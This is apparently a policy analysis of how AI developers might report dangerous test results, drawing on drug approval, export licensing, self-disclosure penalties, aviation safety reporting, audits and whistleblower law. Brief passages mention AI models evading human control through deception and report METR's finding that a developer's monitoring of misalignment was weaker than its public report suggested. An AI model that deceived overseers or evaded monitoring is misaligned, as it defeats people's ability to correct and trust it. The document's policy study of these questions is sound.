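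Investors can now check a company's account against the FDA's letter. In November 2026 Summit Therapeutics announced that the FDA wanted statistically significant evidence that its lung cancer drug prolonged survival, and added that no approved treatment for the same patients had shown this. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, interprets the announcement as hinting that the FDA had raised its standard for approval. The agency had put the letter on its website by 2 December.

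The policy has an uncertain legal basis. Section 314.430 says that before approval "no data or information" in an application is available to the public, apart from the summaries for pending issues. Eva Temkin, a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert*, argues that publishing letters about unapproved drugs therefore breaks the FDA's own rules. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that favours release, nearly concedes the point. Its *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2025) recommends a new regulation and suggests that Congress may have to change the law. The FDA now plans a rule to allow the releases, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*.

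The FDA paused its releases of complete response letters in April 2026, after an unnamed drug maker petitioned for advance notice and a chance to contest redactions, and resumed them in July. On 12 November, Liu (2026) reported another apparent pause in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, but the FDA had posted two of that month's letters by early December. A former commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, had earlier decided against publication because redacting the letters would take too many staff. An AI agency that planned to publish would need a budget for redaction and a statute that authorized publication from the start.

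The FDA can also correct misleading statements without publishing anything. In August 2026 it signed an agreement to share nonpublic information with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what listed companies tell investors. Studna reports that the commission can use the information when it reviews company filings or investigates fraud. An agency that held confidential AI test results could use a similar agreement to catch a developer that told investors a model was safer than the developer's tests showed. But only investors would be sure to benefit, and the arrangement would miss developers that made no public claims.

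### The objection about free-riding rivals

Drug companies reply that publication lets rivals profit from work they didn't pay for. A large trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A competitor that reads the full report can copy the trial's design and avoid its mistakes, or use its data to seek approval in a country that doesn't protect trial data. A rejection letter published while the company is still trying to fix the problem shows competitors where its product is weak.

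The FDA counts some of this as a benefit. When it announced the first release of letters, it complained that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because nobody shared the lessons of a rejection. If companies repeated fewer mistakes, fewer patients would enter trials that were likely to fail. But if rivals gain most of the value of a risky trial, companies may run fewer risky trials, and patients could lose more from that than they gain from the shared lessons.

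Drug law reduces the conflict between publishing data and protecting a company's investment by restricting how rivals can use the data, which helps the company keep its head start after publication. In the United States, a drug with a new active ingredient generally gets five years in which rivals cannot rely on its data to seek approval for a copy. The European Medicines Agency's terms of use also forbid companies from using the published reports to apply for approval.

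AI developers have no equivalent. If a test report reveals a better training method, no law stops a competitor from using it the next day. The free-riding objection is therefore stronger for AI when a report contains methods, but it is much weaker for results. A developer could publish how often its model helped with a simulated cyberattack without explaining how it trained the model, much as the FDA releases trial data but keeps formulas secret. Publishing results could still reveal a trade secret, because, as Hattingh notes, the mere fact that a company has achieved a particular capability may be one.

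### Where drugs and AI models differ

Turner and colleagues could catch misreported trials because each trial had a protocol, in which the company stated what it would measure before it had any results. Later readers could therefore see whether the company had changed its plan. AI developers choose which tests to run, how hard to push the model and when to stop, and they can change all of these after seeing early results. Bommasani and colleagues contrast AI with medicine, citing the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. If two developers published scores on different tests of hacking skill, readers couldn't tell which model was more dangerous.

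Lawmakers could borrow the protocol from drug regulation without waiting for the science of AI testing to mature. A developer would file its test plan with an agency before testing began, then publish the plan with the results. The plan would include the result that would make the developer delay the release. Outsiders could then see whether the developer had dropped a test or changed its threshold, even if they disagreed about what the test measured.

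Some results would be dangerous to publish in any form. Reporting that a drug damages the liver gives almost nobody a new way to hurt people, but publishing prompts that defeated a model's safeguards might give attackers one. The FDA can usually separate safety evidence from manufacturing secrets because they are in different parts of the application. In an AI file, the pages most useful to an attacker may also be the best evidence of the danger. Hattingh's public-interest exception lets developers redact such material on security grounds, but outsiders would find security claims even harder to judge than claims of trade secrecy. Publishing the questions used in a test can also ruin the test, because developers may then train later models on them.

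Publishing after a fixed delay can work for commercial secrets, because they lose value as rivals catch up. The age of a secret matters less when disclosing it could help someone cause harm. A prompt that defeats a safeguard should stay secret until the developer has fixed the fault, and instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous should probably stay secret for good. An agency would have to sort the information in a file by the type of harm disclosure could cause, as well as by age.

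The drug rules also depend on a clear moment of approval, which AI models lack. The nearest equivalent is the day a model goes on sale. But a drug company can normally give an unapproved drug only to people in trials that the FDA knows about, and no such limit applies to a developer's internal use of a model. If a model's file became public only on release, the file for a model that was never sold would stay secret indefinitely, even if the developer's staff relied on that model every day.

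## The case for a national security channel, and how export licensing works

Confidentiality in merger and drug law mainly protects the company that files. But some findings about an AI model could hurt other people if they leaked. For example, if testers found that a model can break into the control systems of power stations, an attacker who read their report would learn that this is possible and might learn how to do it. A third view is that developers should send such findings to national security agencies, which have staff with security clearances, secure facilities for classified material, and the means to warn the people at risk.

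The argument for a national security channel is that security officials may be better able to assess a report and act on it. A developer may be unable to judge whether a model's advice on building a weapon is correct because the facts needed to check it are secret, but officials with clearances can check it. A warning about hacking is useful only if somebody repairs the vulnerable systems before attackers get a similar model, and publication after review would come too late for that. A specialist regulator could keep a closed filing from rivals and journalists, but it might lack the classified knowledge to assess the finding or the contacts to act on it.

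Such a channel could also be narrow. Officials who want to know what a model can do in a cyberattack rarely need to know how the company trained it, so the developer could leave out its most valuable trade secrets.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed proposal of this kind. It adapts a practice from computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. A "dual-use" capability is one that people could use for good or harm. The proposal focuses on those that pose serious risks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

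"Finders", who include developers and independent researchers, would send evidence of such a capability to a clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues call the coordinator. Congress would set it up inside the government. Some finders would have a legal duty to report, and others would do so voluntarily. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", mainly federal agencies organised into working groups with a lead agency for each type of risk. AI companies, providers of computing power and other businesses could also help respond. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public.

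O'Brien and colleagues describe two scenarios. In one, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at finding ways into computer systems, and the government and the developer use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the other, improvements to an open-source biology tool make it noticeably better at designing pathogens. Nobody can recall the tool once people have downloaded it, but reports would let officials follow the tool's progress and develop countermeasures.

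The proposal assumes that tests for these capabilities exist and will improve. Many of the experts interviewed for it pointed out that it also needs a clearer definition of what to report. Without one, companies afraid of penalties might flood the clearinghouse with trivial reports, while others might stay silent because they are unsure the law would protect them.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote while President Biden's reporting order was still in force, and thought the government was poorly organised to use the information it received. The clearinghouse that President Trump later ordered doesn't fill that gap, because it deals with software flaws rather than model capabilities.

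Secrecy also makes it harder to warn the people at risk. The engineers who run a hospital's network or a town's water supply seldom have security clearances, so officials would have to turn a classified finding into unclassified advice that they could send to thousands of people. This may be easy for a software flaw, because the advice can be to install an update. It is harder when no fix exists and the warning would reveal the method of attack.

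Some of the agencies best able to handle a finding may also want to exploit it. Intelligence services use software flaws to spy on foreign targets, and the US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw to the software's maker or keep it secret. If a developer told the National Security Agency that its model had found hundreds of flaws, the agency would have reasons both to get them fixed and to keep some secret for spying. A separate clearinghouse that also informed civilian defenders would make it harder for one agency to withhold a report.

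### From the control list to a licence

Export licensing is the closest precedent for a national security channel, because companies routinely tell national security officials about sensitive technology before sending it abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers civilian products that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing system.

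To find out whether it needs an export licence, a company first checks the Commerce Control List, a public document with ten categories. Many of its entries set technical thresholds. In October 2023, for example, BIS set one threshold for advanced chips at a "total processing performance" of 4,800, a measure that combines a chip's operations per second with the length of the numbers it handles. The maker's engineers can calculate this from the design. The company must also check the destination, the customer and the intended use. A separate public register, the Entity List, names foreign organisations that generally can't receive controlled goods without a licence.

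A company that can't tell which entry covers its product can ask BIS for a classification. It sends the technical specifications, and under the regulations BIS should answer within 14 days. The company learns which rules apply before it ships anything, without admitting a violation.

If the product needs a licence, the company applies, stating what it wants to export, the export's value, who will receive it and how they will use it. Commerce has nine days to decide the application or refer it to the departments of Defense, State and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and Commerce treats silence as no objection. If the departments disagree, the case can go up through interagency committees to the cabinet and finally to the president. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant.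 BIS can then approve the export, with or without conditions, or refuse it.

Officials can also check what the applicant told them. Under the export law (U.S. Code, *§ 4820. Enforcement*), they can inspect the buyer before granting a licence, check afterwards that the goods reached the right place, demand records and subpoena witnesses. An individual can't refuse to comply by invoking the right against self-incrimination, but can claim immunity from having the compelled testimony used in a prosecution.

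### What the export secrecy clause covers

Subsection (h) of the same section requires officials to withhold licence applications, requests for classification, and evidence from investigations. The merger statute protects what companies file, but this clause also protects BIS's answers, including the licences themselves. The public therefore can't normally find out which exports the government has allowed.

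The Secretary of Commerce can release the information after deciding that this would be "in the national interest". A company would struggle to stop such a release, because section 4821 exempts most export-control decisions from the general law on challenging agency action, which companies normally rely on when they sue to keep their files secret. An AI developer that reported under a similar statute would have strong protection against journalists seeking its information, but much less against a decision by the agency's head to release it.

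Reports are also shared widely within the federal government. Officials must share information relevant to enforcement with the other agencies that enforce export law, and can share it case by case with agencies that don't. A developer that wanted only a few specialists to see a finding would need a stricter rule on sharing.

Congress has a right to see the files, and either the chair of a relevant committee or its most senior member from the minority party can request them. A president's allies therefore can't block a request by controlling the committee. Members can't publish what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it is against the national interest, a limit that merger law doesn't set.

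The Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, signed in August 2025, requires the Commerce Department to give Congress some of this information every year without being asked. The annual reports cover licence applications involving organisations on the department's restricted lists in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The department must report who applied, what they wanted to export and to whom, and what it decided. The details of individual applications remain exempt from public disclosure. An AI law could likewise let legislators see how an agency handled developers' reports without making those reports public.

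### Controls imposed by private letter

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes the letters as an informal tool that BIS is using more often, and notes that the chipmaker Nvidia received one in 2025 about exports to China. A letter lets officials act quickly on a danger that the published list doesn't cover. But it binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor selling something similar may be free to keep exporting it and may not know the restriction exists.

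BIS used such a letter in June 2026 to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, and gave the company about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told members of Congress that issuing these letters follows a different process from issuing a licence. S&P Global reports that when they asked whether BIS had analysed the models itself, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. Developers that voluntarily submit models to CAISI therefore can't assume that what its testers learn won't inform decisions to restrict a model.

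### How a company reports its own violation

Export law also gives companies a reason to report violations that officials haven't discovered. BIS's *§ 764.5 Voluntary self-disclosure* sets out a procedure that depends on how serious the violation is. For minor errors, such as a lost record, a company can send a short account and combine several errors into one quarterly submission. BIS generally closes these cases within 60 days with a warning letter or no action.

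For a significant violation, the company sends an initial notice as soon as possible, briefly describing what it suspects and naming a contact. It then has 180 days to investigate and submit a full account. BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years of exports. The account must explain how and when each violation happened, identify everyone involved, and give the quantity and value of the goods. The company attaches supporting documents, including internal memos. An authorised official certifies that everything is true to the best of their knowledge, and lying in a disclosure is a separate violation.

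If the company's full account arrives on time, BIS treats everything in it as disclosed on the date of the initial notice, even violations the company found later. The date matters because a company gets no credit for disclosing a violation if the government has already learned of it from someone else and begun to investigate. Missing the 180-day deadline can reduce or cancel the credit, though it isn't itself a violation. Senior managers must also have authorised the disclosure, so an employee's tip doesn't count.

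This procedure, a short notice followed by a full account, would suit AI incidents. It would meet the Frontier Model Forum's objection to short deadlines and still later give officials an explanation, which SB 53 does not require.

### The discount for disclosure and the price of silence

BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, the penalty guidelines in force in August 2026, roughly halves the starting penalty for a company that discloses. The calculation also depends on whether BIS considers the case "egregious", meaning particularly serious. For a single illegal sale worth $10 million, the starting penalties would be:

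| | Company disclosed | Company did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to $5 million | Up to $10 million |
| Egregious case | Up to $10 million | Up to $20 million |

BIS then adjusts the amount for aggravating and mitigating factors. The law doesn't generally require a company to disclose its own violations, but if it uncovers a significant one and deliberately chooses not to disclose it, BIS can treat that choice as an aggravating factor and seek a heavier penalty. A company might therefore avoid looking for violations. The guidelines partly address this by also considering whether managers had reason to know about the violation and whether the company had an effective compliance programme.

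BIS announced the policy on silence in 2023 and wrote it into its regulations in September 2024, along with two other policy memos (Crowell & Moring's *BIS Amends Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024)). The same rule made some disclosures much more expensive. The starting penalty for an ordinary, self-reported violation had been capped at $125,000, whatever the value of the sale, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). BIS thought the cap was too low to make companies invest in compliance. In the $10 million example, the maximum starting penalty after disclosure rose from $125,000 to $5 million.

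In 2016 BIS reported that fewer than 3% of disclosures had historically resulted in a civil penalty, according to Winston & Strawn's *New Export Control Enforcement Guidance from BIS*. There is less evidence that changing the incentives changes how many companies disclose violations. BIS saw no material change in the number of disclosures after it introduced its fast track for minor violations in 2022, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*. That result was reported when BIS announced its policy on silence, too early to test the effect of that policy.

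### Five settlements

The case of Bosch, the German engineering company, shows how disclosing a violation can reduce the penalty. Between 2020 and 2024, two of its subsidiaries sold sensors and software worth about $72.4 million to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates without a licence. Bosch made the goods outside the United States, but US law covered them because its production equipment depended on American technology. Bosch reported the sales to the US government, and in June 2026 BIS (2026) announced a penalty of $36.2 million, half the value of the sales.

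The Justice Department also declined to prosecute Bosch. Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*, explain that under a March 2026 policy, prosecutors decline a case if the company disclosed voluntarily, cooperated fully and fixed the problem, and no aggravating circumstances warrant prosecution. Bosch reported before finishing its own investigation, and it added 66 people to its trade compliance staff. It agreed to give up $11.4 million in profits, but the department suspended most of that and BIS credited the rest against its own penalty.

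Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, paid far more relative to its sales. It shipped machines worth about $126 million to a restricted Chinese customer through South Korea, and in February 2026 BIS announced a penalty of $252 million, the legal maximum (BIS, 2026). BIS mentioned no self-disclosure in its announcement, and *Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?* (Long, 2026) lists the case among those without one, along with the record $300 million settlement in 2023 by Seagate, a disk-drive maker.

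| Company and year of settlement | Disclosed? | Value of exports | BIS penalty | Penalty as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | Yes | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3% |
| Exyte, 2026 | Yes | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 54% |
| Bosch, 2026 | Yes | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | No | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |
| Seagate, 2023 | No | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |

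The amounts for GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker, come from Supply Chain Dive, and those for Exyte, which builds chip factories, come from Troutman Pepper Locke. Disclosure doesn't explain all the differences in penalties. Seagate did not disclose and paid a smaller share of its sales than Bosch, although BIS settled Seagate's case under the older guidelines. GlobalFoundries and Exyte both disclosed, but Exyte paid a share 18 times as large. The seriousness of the conduct also varied, as Long notes. The published penalty guidelines are better evidence of the discount for disclosure than a comparison of so few cases.

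Timing can matter as much as the decision to disclose. Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, first heard from a whistleblower in April 2022 that staff at its Russian subsidiary might have broken the rules. The company was still investigating when a journalist contacted it that October, and it told the Justice Department days before the article appeared. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) reports that prosecutors considered this too late for full credit. In October 2026 the company avoided prosecution but agreed to pay about $976,000, on sales of less than $500,000. It also paid the Treasury $1.5 million.

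The incentives to disclose violations may be weakening. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that fines are rising while the government does less to train companies in the rules. Troutman Pepper Locke warns that if BIS punishes companies more harshly after they disclose, more of them may deal with violations internally rather than report them. A company that reports only to BIS also generally gets no credit from prosecutors, so it has to satisfy two agencies.

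### What AI reporting would need to borrow

Export licensing depends on rules that companies can read. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so a developer can't check its own model against it the way a chipmaker can check a chip against the export rules. BIS once published a threshold for AI. In January 2025 it introduced a worldwide licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). That May, after the change of president, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. When officials wanted to restrict Anthropic's models a year later, they used a private letter instead.

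A published threshold for hacking ability would still be harder to apply than one for chips. A chip's performance is fixed when it leaves the factory, whereas a model may become more dangerous when someone gives it better tools or more time. A classification service could help by letting a developer describe its test results and get a written answer, within a set time, on whether it had to report further. Officials would also learn from the requests where developers found the rules unclear.

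Exporters have a strong reason to answer the licensing agency's questions, because it can refuse a licence if they don't. The clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues propose would receive and forward reports, and would have no similar power over developers. Giving it that power would turn an early-warning system into a licensing agency, which might make developers slower to send the uncertain early findings it most needs.

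Export law can restrict a developer's foreign employees, as it did at Anthropic, but American staff need no export licence to use a dangerous model inside the United States. A national security channel built only on this law would therefore miss much of a developer's internal use of its models.

Voluntary self-disclosure only works when a company has broken a rule. A developer that discovers its model can help with a cyberattack has broken no law, so there is no penalty to reduce. The procedure could work for a developer that reported an incident late or failed to follow its published safety framework. But halving SB 53's maximum penalty would save the developer only $500,000 per violation, probably less than the scandal would cost if the disclosure leaked.

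A company also has less reason to confess if it doesn't expect to be caught. Suppliers had warned Bosch that its products might need licences, and a journalist found out about Extreme Networks' sales to Russia. Exports leave traces with customers, shippers and customs officers, but a failed safety test on an unreleased model may leave traces only inside the company, where an employee is most likely to reveal it.

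## Whether confidentiality makes reports more honest

The allegations against KKR over its merger filings suggest that confidentiality isn't always enough to make a company candid, although supporters of confidential reporting expect it to make AI developers more so. Its effect depends on what a company gains by disclosing information, what it risks by withholding it, and how likely anyone is to notice the omission.

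### When silence gives a company away

Under some conditions, a company will reveal bad news even when no law requires it to. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached this result independently. In their theory, the company discloses because its audience would treat silence as evidence of bad news.

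Suppose every developer has tested its model and received a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally common. A developer can hide its score but can't fake it. If nobody reported, an official would assume the average, 50, so any developer with a higher score would gain by reporting it. The official would then know that the silent developers had all scored below 50, and would assume 25. Developers with scores between 25 and 50 would now report too, which would lower the assumption to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only a developer with the worst possible score had nothing to gain by reporting.

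It breaks down when the official doesn't know whether the developer has a score at all, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose a quarter of developers never ran the test and can't prove it. An official who hears nothing can't tell whether a developer is ignorant or hiding a bad result. If q is the share of developers that ran the test, unravelling stops at a score of

100 × (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) ÷ q

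If 75% of developers have run the test, those who scored below about 33 stay silent. They make up half of the silent group, and the other half have not run the test. The official assumes a score of 33 for everyone in the group, which is higher than the low scorers' actual results. If 96% had run the test, only developers scoring below about 17 would benefit from silence.

Officials who deal with frontier developers are usually in the position Dye described. In California, for example, an official who receives no summary of internal-use risk can't be sure that the developer ever assessed it. Unlike a promise of secrecy, a law that named the required tests and their dates would let officials treat a missing result as bad news, much as trial registers exposed drug studies whose results never appeared.

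Confidentiality also limits who can respond when a developer doesn't report. If reports are public, customers, insurers and investors can avoid a developer that doesn't publish one. If they are confidential, only the agency knows who hasn't filed, and no federal agency has a general power to hold back a model for that reason.

### When reporting pays

Where the law does require a report, a company that cares only about money will file if

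p × L > C

Here p is the chance that someone will detect a company's failure to report, L is what the company would lose if caught, and C is the cost of reporting. Companies have other motives too, including the consciences of their staff, but the inequality helps to compare penalties. The amounts below are illustrative, except for the statutory penalties.

Suppose a developer finds a serious fault days before a launch and expects that reporting it would cause a delay costing $20 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so staying silent would save the developer $19 million even if it were certain to be caught. Only the other consequences of being caught, such as a scandal, could deter it from staying silent.

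At merger law's maximum penalty of $53,088 a day, the developer would owe about $19.4 million after a year's silence, still slightly less than the cost of the delay, and $38.8 million after two years. If it expected to hide the fault for two years, reporting at the start would be cheaper as long as the chance of detection was above 52%.

Daily penalties can also discourage a company that has already started hiding something from reporting it. Suppose the developer has been silent for a year and reconsiders. Reporting now would cost it the $19.4 million it already owes, plus $20 million to withdraw the model and fix it, or $39.4 million in total. If it waits another year, it will have retired the model and would owe only the $38.8 million penalty if caught. It would therefore do better to stay silent even if it were certain to be caught.

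A discount for self-reporting can give a company that has hidden a fault a reason to come forward. If the agency halved the penalty, as export regulators roughly do, coming forward after a year would cost $29.7 million, which is less on average than staying silent if the chance of detection is above 77%. Waiving the penalty entirely would lower that threshold to 52%, but it would also let companies hide a fault without penalty until they feared discovery.

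A company can also file a report but leave out the worst page. Then p is the chance that someone notices the missing page, which may be much lower than the chance that someone notices a missing report.

### Which terms secrecy changes

| Part of the inequality | Effect of keeping reports secret |
|---|---|
| Cost of reporting: copying by rivals, lawsuits, bad press | Falls |
| Cost of reporting: delay or restrictions imposed by the agency | Unchanged |
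| Loss on detection: legal penalty | Unchanged |
| Loss on detection: damaged reputation | Unchanged if the agency announces violations, lower if it doesn't |
| Chance of detection by inspectors with access to company records | Unchanged |
| Chance of detection by researchers, journalists and rivals who read the reports | Falls |

Secrecy can therefore make a company either more or less likely to report. Suppose publication would add $5 million to the $20 million cost of reporting. With the two-year penalty of $38.8 million, reporting would save the company money if the chance of detection was above 65% for a published report, or above 52% for a confidential one. If inspectors would find the fault 60% of the time either way, the company would report only if the report stayed confidential. But if outsiders do most of the detecting, the chance might be 70% when reports are public and 40% when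 they are secret, and the company would report only under the public system.

Confidentiality can't protect developers from how the agency itself reacts to their reports. After the export controls on Anthropic, some developers may fear that reaction more than they fear their rivals.

### What pilots tell NASA

Aviation has the best-known confidential reporting system. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

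The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. A year later it had the space agency NASA receive and analyse the reports, because NASA has no power to punish pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts read each report and may phone its author. They then remove identifying details and send back a dated slip as proof of filing. FAA rules bar the FAA from using the report against its author, except in cases involving an accident or a crime.

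The dated slip matters because the FAA separately promises limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence, provided they reported to NASA within ten days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA also must not have found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

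NASA received about 400 reports a month at first. It now receives roughly 100,000 a year and has collected more than two million in all. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes under the right conditions. But it doesn't show how much confidentiality contributed, because the system combined confidentiality with immunity and a neutral recipient.

NASA warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, only the minimum number of times it happened. Immunity also affects what people report. It most helps a pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude and suspects that a controller saw it on radar. It does little for a pilot whose mistake nobody noticed, and nothing for one who broke a rule on purpose. What people report therefore depends partly on the FAA's ability to detect violations by radar, and AI regulators have no comparable way to detect them.

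The system also depends on a large pool of possible reporters. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but there are too few frontier developers to hide one. Individual engineers would be easier to protect, so an AI version might work better for staff reporting near-misses than for companies' formal filings. The FAA's exclusions are also worth copying, since a developer shouldn't be able to escape a penalty for deliberate concealment by filing a report.

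### What AI companies have shared so far

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to share with governments and each other information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

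Four of the questions concerned information sharing:

- All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.
- Nine showed evidence of sharing information with other companies.
- Seven belonged to a forum that shared information about risks, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum.
- Two, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the institute.

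Companies readily joined a forum, which required little of them, but few could show that they had told officials anything sensitive. The commitments had no penalties and no monitoring, so p and L in the inequality were both close to zero. However, under this method, a company that had briefed officials in secret and never mentioned it would also have scored zero, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may not be free to reveal what they shared.

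The European Union offers an imperfect test of combining a legal duty to report with confidentiality. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns of underreporting under the act. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code written in the Ruby programming language. The company has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about which incidents the duty covers, and recommends stronger incentives to report voluntarily. Another possible reason is that, although the act's promise of secrecy already applied, the Commission could not fine developers until August, so companies had little to lose by staying silent.

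### What METR found in Anthropic's internal report

Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) and keeps a fuller one internal. The differences between them show what a company will tell a trusted reader but not the public. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of that section for METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

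They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because the company's safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

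Anthropic had thus given METR evidence that made the company look worse, as supporters of confidential filing would predict. But anyone who relied on the public version would have thought the monitoring was better than it was, which is what supporters of publication would expect. The public learned of the problem only because METR could publish its opinion of the evidence, though not the evidence itself. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

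Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal report, so they could spot what Anthropic had kept from the public but not what it had left out of both versions. They could also judge Anthropic's reasoning, and an earlier review by METR (2026) shows the value of doing so. In February Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. An accurate report can still reach the wrong conclusion, so an agency that received confidential filings would need staff who could judge the reasoning in them.

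### Employees who come forward

Employees are the people most likely to know that a report is incomplete. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. This applies when they tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform their officers and directors of these disclosures at least quarterly.

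SB 53's whistleblower protection has several gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who comes across a hidden test result doesn't qualify, and neither does a contractor. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but mainly when they report something they reasonably believe to be illegal, and it may be legal to keep quiet about a dangerous capability. SB 53's list of protected recipients also leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. An employee who reported a false filing only to that office would have to rely on the general law.

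The act offers no reward either. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The same share of SB 53's maximum penalty would be at most $300,000 per violation. An employee at a frontier developer could easily lose more than that in salary and shares.

Confidential filing makes it harder for employees to notice when a report is misleading. A researcher who reads a misleading public report can see that her results are missing, but she may never see a confidential filing. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the developer to show each part of a filing to the staff whose work it describes before an executive certifies the filing. More people inside the company would see it, but most of them would already know its contents.

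### Auditors and who chooses them

An auditor can look for omissions without waiting for an employee to take a risk. Few developers had promised much internal checking of this kind when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. The study scored only written policies, so some companies may do more in practice, but outsiders can't hold them to practices they never promised.

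Outside auditors have a conflict of interest if the company they examine chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a test of one remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

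Measuring smoke from a chimney is easier than judging whether a model is safe, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI, though the conflict of interest should. Illinois requires independent audits from 2028. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that federal law require developers to use external evaluators. Under its plan, The Decoder reports, each developer would hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient.

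The government could assess developers itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that a proposed federal framework relies on private assessors, an industry that someone would have to build from scratch. It argues that government assessment could be faster because there are only about five frontier developers to examine. Government assessors would also avoid the problem of fees, though they could still face political pressure.

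### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit can miss what happens between visits. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

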